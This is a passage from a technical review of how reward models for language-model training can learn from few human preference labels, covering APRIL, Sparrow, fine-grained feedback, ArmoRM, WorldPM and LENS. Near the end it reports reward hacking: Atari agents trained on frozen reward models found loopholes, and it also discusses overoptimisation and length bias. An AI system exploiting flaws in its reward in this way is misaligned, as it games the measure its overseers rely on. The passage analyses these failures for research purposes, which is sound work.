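Ten choices with APRIL raised the score more than a hundred with SPPI. Similarly, in the 2018 experiments, APRIL after ten rounds matched or beat SPPI after a hundred. But SPPI is a weak baseline, because it barely improves in a hundred rounds. A better comparison is the score of 49.2 that the same search reached when its reward was the true quality of each summary. Ten choices with APRIL closed about 13% of the gap between the formula's 37.3 and that score, and a hundred closed 29%.

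Ten choices probably can't achieve much more. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so even error-free answers couldn't single out the best of 5,000 candidates. The starting formula is also essential. When Gao and colleagues ranked the candidates by the learned weights alone, none of their ways of choosing pairs beat the formula after ten choices.

Tests with people support the simulations, but they were small. In 2019, seven people each made ten choices on three topics, then compared the resulting summary with one made without their help. They preferred the adapted summary in 15 of 21 judgements (86%, 71% and 57% on the three topics). Seven people also compared summaries from APRIL and SPPI. They preferred APRIL's 82% and 75% of the time on two topics and were evenly split on the third, which was about a single event, the removal of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin.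 In the 2018 paper, everyone preferred APRIL's summaries, but those were based on choices by a simulated perfect user.

The participants had also read two 200-word abstracts of each topic before they began, because the news was years old. A real user wouldn't have these abstracts, and anyone who had read them would have little need for a 100-word summary.

Ten choices take about seven minutes, or $3.60 of labour at $30 an hour. That is reasonable for an analyst who would otherwise read about 6,000 words of articles. But the cost recurs for every new topic and every new reader. After 5,000 topics, people would have made 50,000 choices, as many as in the worked example of a conventional dataset, and the next topic would still need ten more.

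### Asking only about possible winners

Sorting thousands of poor summaries into the right order wastes a reader's time. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* (Simpson, Gao and Gurevych, 2019) extended APRIL to avoid this. The method estimates each candidate's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then selects the candidate with the highest expected improvement for the reader to judge. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate might beat the current favourite, counting losses as zero.

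Suppose two candidates trail the favourite, one by 0.5 points and the other by 3, and the uncertainty in each gap has a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is about 0.2 for the closer candidate and 0.0004 for the other. Ranking by uncertainty alone would score the two equally, while ranking by expected improvement scores the closer candidate about 500 times as high.

The method also starts from the predictions of a general model instead of treating every candidate alike. In one example, when someone asks whether whiskey goes bad in the freezer, a general model picked an answer about chilling a drink without diluting it. After ten choices, the interactive method found one that explained that freezing doesn't harm strong spirits. Simpson and colleagues report that, across such questions, it picked the best answer 25% more accurately after ten rounds than the next-best method,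 and that it produced better news summaries than APRIL. Choosing comparisons is harder for large language models, because their possible outputs don't fit in a fixed list.

### Making extra pairs from existing summaries

A developer may already have documents with summaries that people wrote for some other purpose. Each can supply comparisons without anyone being paid to choose. Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022), in *Make The Most of Prior Data*, construct three pairs from each document:

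- For topic, the document's own summary beats a summary of another document chosen at random.
- For length, a long machine-written summary beats a short one.
- For quality, the human-written summary beats a machine-written one of similar length.

Two thousand Reddit posts therefore yield 6,000 comparisons. The reward model learns to place each document and its summaries as points in a space, with better summaries closer to the document. If $d$ is the distance from the document, the training loss for a pair is

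$$\max(0,\; d_{\text{better}} - d_{\text{worse}} + \text{margin})$$

With a margin of 1, a better summary at distance 2 and a worse one at distance 2.5 give a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the worse summary is at least 1 unit farther away than the better one. A second term in the loss limits how much of the original text's meaning the points lose.

Unlike APRIL, Nguyen and colleagues' method improves one summariser for all documents. They first trained an extractive summariser on human-written summaries. It then produced two summaries of each new document, a simulated user chose between them, and the researchers updated both the reward model and the summariser.

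They also mixed old documents into this later training. Randomly chosen ones made the summariser worse, but it improved with documents that were similar to the new ones or whose summaries the reward model scored poorly. After 64 choices on Reddit posts, the summariser had a ROUGE-1 score of 28.6 with similar old documents and 26.0 without any. On American bills, the scores after 96 choices were 30.3 and 29.4. With only four new documents, the summariser improved when it also trained on well-chosen old ones and got worse when it didn't. The paper reports ROUGE scores 2–5% higher than APRIL's across Reddit posts, American bills and Japanese news.

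A simulated user made all of these choices. It picked the summary with more ROUGE overlap with a human-written one, except that 10% of the time it picked at random. ROUGE was also the measure of success. The results therefore show that the method reaches a known target in fewer steps, but not whether it would satisfy readers who want something different from the human-written summaries.

The ready-made pairs are also less informative than one would expect from their number. A summariser that copies sentences from a document can't produce a summary of a different document, so the topic pairs help only if they also teach the reward model to mark down stray sentences from the right document. The length pairs carry a bigger risk. Nguyen and colleagues justify them with research in which people found longer summaries clearer and more informative. But OpenAI's reward model already gave length more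 weight than people did, even without labels designed to reward it, and pairs that always favour the longer summary would teach that same mistake directly.

### Seven qualities and 940 comparisons

Nath and colleagues, whose work on product reviews came up earlier, reduce what the comparisons have to teach. An ordinary reward model reads the text and must discover for itself what people care about. In their method, specialists from an online shop helped to name seven qualities in advance:

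- covering every aspect of the product that the reviews discuss
- reporting each opinion correctly
- covering all the opinions
- being concise but complete
- staying relevant to the product
- avoiding invented claims
- using correct language

A language model, Mistral-7B, reads the reviews and a summary and scores each quality from 0 to 5. A small neural network, $f$, then turns the seven scores, $v$, into one reward. Only this small network learns from preference labels, with the usual loss:

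$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(f(v_{\text{preferred}}) - f(v_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

(The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would teach the network to favour rejected summaries, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Three researchers experienced in summarising opinions labelled 940 pairs and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63. A model with seven inputs needs far fewer labels than one with thousands. According to the bound by Zhu and colleagues, a model with 4,096 inputs would need 585 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, although the bound exaggerates how many more a larger network needs.

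The method also makes the reward easier to inspect. When Nath and colleagues changed one score at a time, the score for avoiding invented claims affected the reward most. The annotators said invented claims were their main reason for rejecting a summary.

The policy was BART-Large, which is older and much smaller than Mistral. Scoring new summaries throughout training would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers used a fixed collection of about 185,000 summaries. Mistral had written these on request, some good, some slightly bad and some very bad. PPO then raised or lowered the probability of each summary according to its reward. The policy's own new outputs were never scored during training, so this experiment can't show whether the reward model would remain accurate as the policy changed.

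### Where did the improvement come from?

The paper's comparisons make it possible to separate the effect of the preference labels from everything else. A "supervised" version of BART-Large only imitated Mistral's summaries. Another version trained with PPO on the plain average of the seven scores, which needs no preference labels. The full method replaced that average with the reward learned from the 940 comparisons. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures how far a summary's words follow the same order as a reference's:

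| Test set | Best earlier system | Supervised | Average of seven scores | Learned reward | Share of gain without preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAZON-R | 14.69 | 18.07 | 18.81 | 19.23 | 91% |
| AMAZON-RDQ | 16.45 | 17.63 | 18.36 | 18.84 | 80% |
| FLIPKART-R | 16.59 | 22.56 | 22.74 | 23.30 | 92% |
| FLIPKART-RDQ | 16.35 | 19.04 | 19.39 | 19.46 | 98% |
| OPOSUM-R | 15.92 | 20.35 | 21.74 | 22.02 | 95% |
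| OPOSUM-RDQ | 16.10 | 19.28 | 20.13 | 20.88 | 84% |

On AMAZON-R, the full method beat the best earlier system by 4.54 points. Imitating Mistral's summaries supplied 3.38 of those points and averaging the seven scores another 0.74. The 940 comparisons added 0.42. Their contribution was positive on all six test sets but never exceeded 0.75 points. (These are revised test sets. On all three original ones, the full method scored below the best earlier system, though only slightly on FLIPKART. The researchers blame flaws such as reference summaries written in the first person.)

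The gain is probably small partly because the qualities often improve together. In the labelled pairs, the preferred summaries scored higher on average for all seven qualities, with an overall mean of 4.04 against 3.11 for the rejected ones. If most pairs follow this pattern, a plain average already puts them in the right order, and the learned weights matter only for the rest.

ROUGE may miss what readers value, and the seven scores helped more in the human evaluation. Three experts ranked summaries for the 32 products in the original AMAZON test set. Against an earlier system, OP-SUM-GEN, the supervised version won 38% of the comparisons and lost 31%, a much smaller advantage than ROUGE suggests. The version trained on the plain average won 56% and lost 25%. The version trained on the learned reward won 68%, the figure in the paper's abstract, and also lost 25%. Rewarding the seven qualities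 therefore improved the summaries in the experts' judgement, but here too a large part of the benefit needed no preference labels.

When the experts compared the learned reward directly with the plain average, they preferred the learned reward 46% of the time and the average 31% of the time, or about 15 products against 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in five.

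GPT-4 chose the two versions almost equally often on AMAZON and OPOSUM+, at 46% to 44%. On the 147 products in the FLIPKART set, it chose the version with the learned reward by 54% to 30%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Learning the weights therefore probably helps with some products, though human judges might not agree with GPT-4.

### How large is the saving in labels?

Nath and colleagues say that their method needs 21 times fewer preference labels, based on comparing their 940 labels with the roughly 20,000 in the smallest public preference dataset. That dataset isn't about product reviews, and nobody had shown that 20,000 was the smallest number needed. Ziegler and colleagues taught GPT-2 a style with 5,000 labels, and Böhm and colleagues trained a useful reward model for news summaries on at most 5,000 pairs. Compared with 5,000 labels, using 940 would be about a fivefold saving.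 But those tasks aren't about product reviews either, so neither ratio measures how many labels the method saves when summarising reviews.

Measuring how many labels the method saves would require training an ordinary reward model on product-review comparisons, with the same policy and collection of summaries, and finding how many labels it needs to match the seven-quality version. The researchers didn't run ordinary RLHF because, they explain, it needs a huge amount of preference data. They add that leaving it out doesn't affect their conclusions, since they weren't proposing a new RLHF algorithm. That is a fair defence of the claim that their method works with 940 labels, but it doesn't show how many labels the method saves.

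One model was trained directly on the same 940 comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. On AMAZON-R, the DPO model scored 15.03 on ROUGE-L, below even the supervised version. Its summaries were also much longer, averaging 139 words on the AMAZON products against 82 for the full method.

The labels may explain the length. The annotators liked specific details, so preferred summaries in the 940 pairs averaged 85 words and rejected ones 67. DPO trains on the text and could learn to favour longer summaries. The small network takes only seven scores as input, one of which rewards conciseness, so it has less opportunity to learn the same preference. This is some evidence that scoring named qualities helps a model trained on a small dataset avoid learning a misleading pattern.

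But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of naming the qualities, because DPO learned from 940 pairs while the full method's policy trained on about 185,000 scored summaries. The human evaluation also left out DPO, so only automatic measures show that it did worse.

The method would save only a modest amount of money in any case. An annotator read about 790 words per comparison, which takes a little over three minutes. If all three annotators judged every pair at $30 an hour, the 940 comparisons cost about $4,600, and 5,000 would have cost about $25,000. Paying the specialists to meet and agree on the seven qualities would use up part of the $20,000 difference. The method is more attractive where each comparison needs an expensive judge, such as a doctor, if a language model can score the qualities reliably. Nath and colleagues tested only product reviews and warn that Mistral's scores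 might not work as well in another field without further training.

They also chose BART-Large partly because larger language models, including Mistral, already summarised reviews well, so any improvement would have been hard to attribute to their method. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much 940 comparisons would improve a summariser that is already good.

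## Does scoring each quality separately save labels?

Scoring each quality separately can draw more information from each output, but people often spend longer on each one. In the best test with equal human time, a question-answering model trained on marked errors did somewhat better than one trained on comparisons of whole answers. Designs that save more labels have a language model do the scoring, so much of the information comes from that model.

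### What each design asks of people

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and judged whether it had. Given the conversation and the text of a rule, a reward model estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken that rule. Raters also compared whole replies, as in ordinary RLHF, and DeepMind trained a separate reward model on those choices.

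Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. The workers then corrected the answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

For HelpSteer2, annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues described each grade in words. A 2 for helpfulness, for example, means that the answer was partly useful but missed the user's overall goal. Even these scales combine qualities that can conflict. A 2 for correctness can mean that the answer left things out, contained false information, or both.

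The other two designs need less work from people. In *compositional preference models*, a language model scores the qualities and people supply only overall comparisons. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, learns 19 scores from ratings that other projects had already collected.

### Fewer conversations, more judgements

DeepMind tested whether using specific rules reduces the amount of data needed. It held out 30% of 538 conversations for testing, which left about 377 for training. One classifier predicted whether the chatbot had broken each rule, while the other predicted only whether it had broken any rule at all.

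The rule-by-rule classifier ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a harmless one with probability 0.85, and the general classifier did so with probability 0.77. With half the training conversations, the probabilities fell to 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-by-rule classifier did better with about 190 conversations than the general one did with 377.

That halves the number of conversations but not the human work. Two raters checked each rule in each conversation, and no rater checked more than five rules per conversation. If there were 15 rules, each conversation would need six readings, compared with two if two people answered one general question about it. Half as many conversations would then need 50% more readings in total.

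The general classifier had an advantage here too, because its labels came from the rule-by-rule judgements, which are less noisy than answers to a general question. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, raters scored 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked about harm in general. Part of the gap between the two classifiers may also come from their design, since one answered yes or no in words and the other used a new output layer.

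In Sparrow's usual training, raters judged only one rule per conversation, which avoids the repeated reading but means that each rule needs its own conversations. Training didn't improve Sparrow's resistance to attacks on five rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had collected less data for these rules, to protect raters' well-being.

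### The same six minutes

Wu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of the human time each method takes. Marking and correcting the errors in one answer took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65. Comparing all six pairs among four answers to the same question took about as long and cost the same. For 2,853 training questions, each method therefore cost about $4,700.

The workers then judged the trained policies on 200 new questions. The policy trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer on 19.5% of the questions and the less complete one on 9.5%, with ties on the rest. It also made fewer factual errors. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of the time and lost 24.5%. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. So the evidence that this policy was better is stronger for the qualities the workers had marked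 than for answers as a whole.

Separating the qualities may not be the main reason for the improvement. The marked errors also show where each error is, so Wu and colleagues could reward the policy after each phrase or sentence, while the comparison method gave one reward at the end. They tested the effect of location alone in an experiment on toxic text, where an existing classifier scored toxicity and no other quality was scored. Rewarding each sentence lowered the toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when one reward covered the whole text.

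The reward models' accuracy is also hard to compare, because their labels were made differently. The model for completeness predicted 70.9% of test pairs correctly and the one for overall preference 57.2%. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that overall verdicts are more ambiguous. But a program constructed the completeness pairs by checking sampled answers against the workers' corrections, so those labels probably contained less human inconsistency.

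The experiment also includes a model trained on answers that people wrote, a baseline that OpenAI had considered too expensive for summaries. Writing an answer takes about 15 minutes, while marking the errors in one takes about six. The policy trained on marked errors gave more complete answers than this model on 22% of questions and less complete answers on 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its answers were also more factual, so six minutes of marking was at least as useful in this experiment as 15 minutes of writing.

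### Five ratings or one?

Asking about more qualities doesn't always improve the reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared ratings with comparisons on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated both answers on the five attributes. They then chose the better one, marked whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. The researchers trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on the different labels and tested them on RewardBench:

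| Labels used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the training used the strength of each preference. Adding the four extra attributes didn't help on this test. The score fell slightly, from 93.0 to 92.4, which may be due to chance. Written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write out the reason before naming the winner scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0.

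The two kinds of label aren't perfectly matched. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 7,118 pairs. A comparison model learns little from two equally good answers, but their ratings can still be useful. Annotators also rated the answers before comparing them, so their choices may have been more careful than quick comparisons would be.

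The experiment measured accuracy rather than annotation time, but a rough calculation shows how much time extra questions can add. If reading a prompt and two answers takes four minutes and each question takes 30 seconds, a pair takes 4.5 minutes to label with one choice and nine minutes with ten ratings (five per answer). Rating five attributes would then save time only if it cut the number of pairs needed by more than half.

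### Changing the weights without new labels

The extra questions are easier to justify if a developer expects priorities to change. Most of these designs add up separate scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3, factual accuracy 0.5 and completeness 0.3. With invented scores for two answers, raising the weight of relevance to 0.4 changes the winner:

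| | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total, relevance at 0.3 | Total, relevance at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.645 | **0.735** |
| Long answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | **0.670** | 0.710 |

The same change had a large effect in real training. With relevance at 0.4, the policy's answers became 24% shorter. As measured by the reward models, the share of phrases without a relevance error rose from 51% to 64%, but the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 82% to 76%. Each new setting required another training run (about 15 hours on two processors) but no human labels.

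Wu and colleagues chose the weights by trying a range of settings and picking one that let all three rewards rise during training. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't measure how much relevance readers would give up for accuracy.

How the scores are combined matters as much as how they are weighted. During training, Sparrow's rule reward was the average of the scores for all the rules. With 23 rules, one certain violation lowers that average only from 1 to 0.96, before rescaling. When choosing among finished replies, Sparrow instead multiplied the rule scores and took a root, so a score of 0 on any rule would eliminate a reply.

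ArmoRM, the reward model from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses a small network to weight the 19 scores according to the prompt, so the fixed $w_k$ in the formula becomes $w_k(x)$. Safety can get a large weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one when the user wants help with mathematics. The network learned these weights from more than 970,000 existing comparisons.

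ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM had also trained on more data, so the gain doesn't show that separate scores need fewer labels. But its training method makes old labels easier to reuse. When a dataset has ratings for only some of the 19 qualities, training skips the missing ones, so developers can pool datasets whose annotators rated different qualities.

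Later papers reuse such scores for new goals. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns HelpSteer2's ratings into many targets to test how well a model can adapt to each from a few examples. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) creates training preferences by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's scores. This requires no new human labels, but the paper also uses ArmoRM to evaluate the results, so the test can't detect ArmoRM's mistakes.

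### When a language model does the scoring

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, asked a language model to score answers from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, and added length as a fourteenth. They fitted the weights to human comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\,[r_k(A) - r_k(B)]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with only 14 weights to learn. The researchers trained pairs of models on separate sets of 100 to 10,000 comparisons and checked whether both models gave similar scores. The compositional models' scores were consistently similar with about 500 or more comparisons, while those of ordinary reward models often differed, especially on small datasets.

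Agreement between two models doesn't measure accuracy, since a formula that ignored the labels would agree with itself perfectly. In a more useful test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared that answer with a random one from the same 16. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the compositional model's choice won 74.2% of the time and an ordinary reward model's won 58.8%. Both models used the same comparisons and the same underlying network, Flan-T5. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the compositional model's choice won 81.0% of the time. On a set of Reddit questions, however, the two Flan-T5 versions were nearly equal, at 58.0% for the compositional model and 56.4% for the ordinary one.

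Most of the improvement didn't depend on preference labels. When Flan-T5 scored only helpfulness, its choices won 70.7% of the time, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gain over the ordinary reward model. With only one score, there is nothing to trade off, so preference labels can't change the ranking once developers assume that more helpfulness is better. Nath and colleagues' results on product reviews followed a similar pattern.

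The compositional models were also harder to overoptimise. Go and colleagues tested this with a gold model and best-of-*n* sampling, as in the earlier overoptimisation experiments. For the Flan-T5 version, the correlation between the gold score and the model's own score was 0.93 on both datasets. For the ordinary reward model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.06. Being harder to overoptimise might reduce the need for fresh labels, but the experiment only selected answers from an unchanged model and didn't train a policy.

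A language model's scores can also be wrong in ways that comparisons don't correct. One answer in the study attributed the *Mona Lisa* to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". GPT-3.5 rated its factual accuracy slightly above the average for all answers, and gave it the same score for detail as an answer that correctly named Leonardo. Training adjusts only 14 weights, so it can reduce the influence of the accuracy score but can't correct the score itself.

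### Scores that rise together

Naming the qualities doesn't stop them from being correlated, and most of Go and colleagues' features rose and fell together. The fitted weights depended heavily on which language model did the scoring, although the human comparisons were the same:

| Quality | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Attention to the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
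| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |

Because the scores are correlated, the individual weights are poorly determined, so the last column doesn't show that people dislike readable answers. Using only the six leading features gave a win rate of 75.4%, about the same as using all 14.

In ArmoRM, most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. The weights used to combine them can't be negative, so no choice of weights could cancel this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts just enough of the verbosity score from each of the other scores to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. Like any fixed length penalty, this can also remove credit a longer answer earns by covering more, and the correlation may return on prompts unlike those in the reference dataset.

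Scoring named qualities separately doesn't necessarily make a reward model's inner workings simpler. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how preferences form across the layers of ArmoRM and of a reward model with a single score. In the single-score model, half of the final score difference between two answers had consistently appeared by about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier on average but varied much more from pair to pair.

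### Qualities missing from the list

Scoring each quality separately misses any quality that nobody thought to list. When DeepMind's raters looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific harm rules covered. Raters looking for violations of one rule were better at finding them, especially when the rule was one they might not think of themselves, such as the one on financial advice. A developer may therefore need both kinds of probing, which raises the cost.

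When Wu and colleagues trained a policy without the relevance score, its answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the source passages. Without the factual score, its answers were direct, but they didn't draw on the passages and contained many made-up facts. Overall comparisons can catch faults that the separate scores don't cover, so it makes sense to keep buying some of both.

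## How far can earlier tasks and free data stretch a small set of labels?

A small set of comparisons is more useful when the system has already learned from a cheaper source. On Atari games, starting from recordings of a person playing typically halved the number of comparisons needed. For chatbots, training a reward model first on millions of forum votes made it much better at recognising correct maths and code, but only slightly better at predicting which answers people like. Researchers have also made extra training data from existing labels, though the tests of this are weaker.

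### What a few hours of comparisons can teach

Games and simulated robots needed few labels from the start. Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues tried their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared clips, taking 3–5 seconds per pair. After 700 comparisons, less than an hour's work, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward formula.

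The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. On Qbert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. A program that moves at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

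The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Single frames would have required many more comparisons. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to choose useful pairs to label. They trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. They call their measure of uncertainty crude. Reward models may also disagree about a pair because it is hard to judge, which would make its label less reliable.

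The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one game cost about $25, so needing fewer labels for a game saves very little money. Games are useful for research because they have a true score, which lets researchers measure success exactly and replace the human judge with a program that always prefers the clip with more points.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

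An untrained program presses buttons more or less at random, so its clips look alike and comparing them teaches little. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by having a person play first. They also pointed out that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. A person who takes four seconds per choice makes 900 choices an hour, which provide at most 900 bits, and mistakes reduce that further.

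Their program first learned to imitate the recorded games. It then trained by RLHF, while an annotator kept comparing clips of its latest play. The program stored its past play without rewards, and each time it trained on a stored moment, it scored that moment with the current reward model. New labels could therefore correct what it learned from old play.

In some runs, the researchers also created labels automatically by pairing each early clip with a clip of the human player and marking the human's as better. An initial batch of 500 comparisons yielded 1,000 extra pairs. As with pairs built from reference summaries, this method depends on the human example actually being better.

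Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress from comparisons alone. On Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 comparisons without them. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough to improve results significantly.

On most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and on Enduro they did harm because the human player was fairly poor. The automatic labels also hurt on Breakout, where the player never used the best strategy of tunneling behind the wall of bricks, so the reward model learned to prefer mediocre play.

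The estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time comes from simulated labels. Human annotators took part only in runs that included demonstrations, so no experiment measured how many human labels the demonstrations saved. Human labels were about as good as simulated ones on most games but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators tended to prefer clips where the program seemed to be exploring, and this trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Choosing pairs by disagreement didn't help here either, since it did no better than random choice and slowed the updates to the reward model.

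Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new programs from scratch on the same games. This didn't do significantly better than collecting labels during training in any game. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the new programs found loopholes in the reward models and there were no new labels to penalize them. If a reward model can fail on a second run of the same game, a developer shouldn't expect it to work on a new task without fresh labels.

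### Votes from web forums

Readers of question-and-answer sites have long judged answers for free. In 2021 Askell and colleagues proposed training reward models on these judgements first, then on paid labels. They found that this made small sets of labels more useful, but they tested it with at most 5,000 human preferences and only on data similar to the training set.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried the idea on a much larger scale at Alibaba. They paired replies to the same post on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the reply with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They added one upvote to a reply if the asker had accepted it. This gave about 15 million pairs. They trained language models of up to 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, then continued training on conventional preference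 datasets.

The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model with and without the votes, after an adjustment for length and formatting:

| Test | 7,000 labels: without → with | 100,000 labels: without → with | 800,000 labels: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct maths answers | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
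| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Spotting good-looking wrong answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

With 7,000 labels, the votes raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on maths and code and by 2 points on people's own choices. The gains were mostly smaller with the two larger datasets, where the votes slightly lowered accuracy on harmlessness.

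The 7,000 labels plus votes did better than 100,000 labels without them on maths, code and people's choices. At $9.40 each, the extra 93,000 labels would cost about $870,000. But the three datasets come from different sources, and without votes the 100,000 labels predicted people's choices barely better than the 7,000. HelpSteer2, the smallest, was also the one with the careful checking described earlier. So the votes may not have helped as much as 93,000 equally good labels would. The 800,000 labels alone still predicted people's choices better than 7,000 labels plus votes.

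The votes are fairly informative even without any paid labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on 800,000 pairs of replies predicted 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices. A model of the same size trained on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels predicted 62.1%, before the adjustment for style. Training on pairs from the mathematics site alone gave 62.9%, so the model learned something more general from the votes than which answers to programming questions work.

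The forum mattered more than the topic. With the same number of pairs from each site, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% for StackExchange, 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. On the Chatbot Arena choices, accuracy with the Reddit pairs was only 55.1%.

### When votes mislead

Votes on two replies differ from a direct comparison because many readers never see both. A reply posted within minutes also has more time to collect votes than a better one posted a month later, and more people vote on all the replies to a popular question.

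Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with small and large vote gaps. They concluded that the size of the gap didn't matter, which is right for most of their tests, but on RewardBench the model trained on gaps of one or two votes scored 79.9%, while the others scored between 84% and 86%. Wide gaps may reflect timing and popularity as well as quality, which would offset some of their advantage in reliability.

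Early in training, the model also relied on length more than the voters did. It picked the winning reply 82% of the time when the winner was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter reply won then rose slowly with more data, so a reward model trained on a modest number of votes may mostly prefer long answers.

As the number of pairs grew, the models improved steadily at spotting flawed answers, and the largest also improved at recognising correct ones. But on tests of subjective preference, including the Chatbot Arena choices, the models levelled off or got worse. The researchers suspect that the models came to favour concise answers while many of the judges liked long ones, but adjusting for length didn't make the scores rise with more data. They conclude that progress on matters of taste depends more on better ways of collecting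 labels than on more forum data.

There is some evidence that the benefit carries over to the policy. Alibaba trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on its own labels, one of which had first been trained on the votes, and used each to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained with the reward model that started from the votes scored 78.1 instead of 73.5 on the company's creative writing test and 64.5 instead of 56.6 on its coding test. The difference was very small on two of the three public tests. Outsiders can't check the company's own tests, and the paper doesn't report how many labels the reward models were trained on.

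### Artificial pairs from 1,000 labels

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) describes LENS, a method that creates new preference pairs from existing labels. Unlike votes, these pairs add no new human judgements. LENS avoids the slow step of writing new answers by working with embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent answers inside a language model.

A small network (a variational autoencoder) learns to compress each embedding to as few as 16 numbers and then rebuild it. Its training also pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. The researchers add a little random noise to the compressed numbers before rebuilding the embedding, which produces a slightly different one. They pair the new versions of preferred answers with rejected ones and train a small reward model on the real and artificial pairs together.

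They started from 1,000 comparisons, either from Anthropic's dialogue data or from OpenAI's summaries. To test each reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers and scored the choice with Skywork, a reward model trained on other data:

| Training data | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded eightfold with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| Expanded eightfold with newly written answers | 1.93 | 1.23 |

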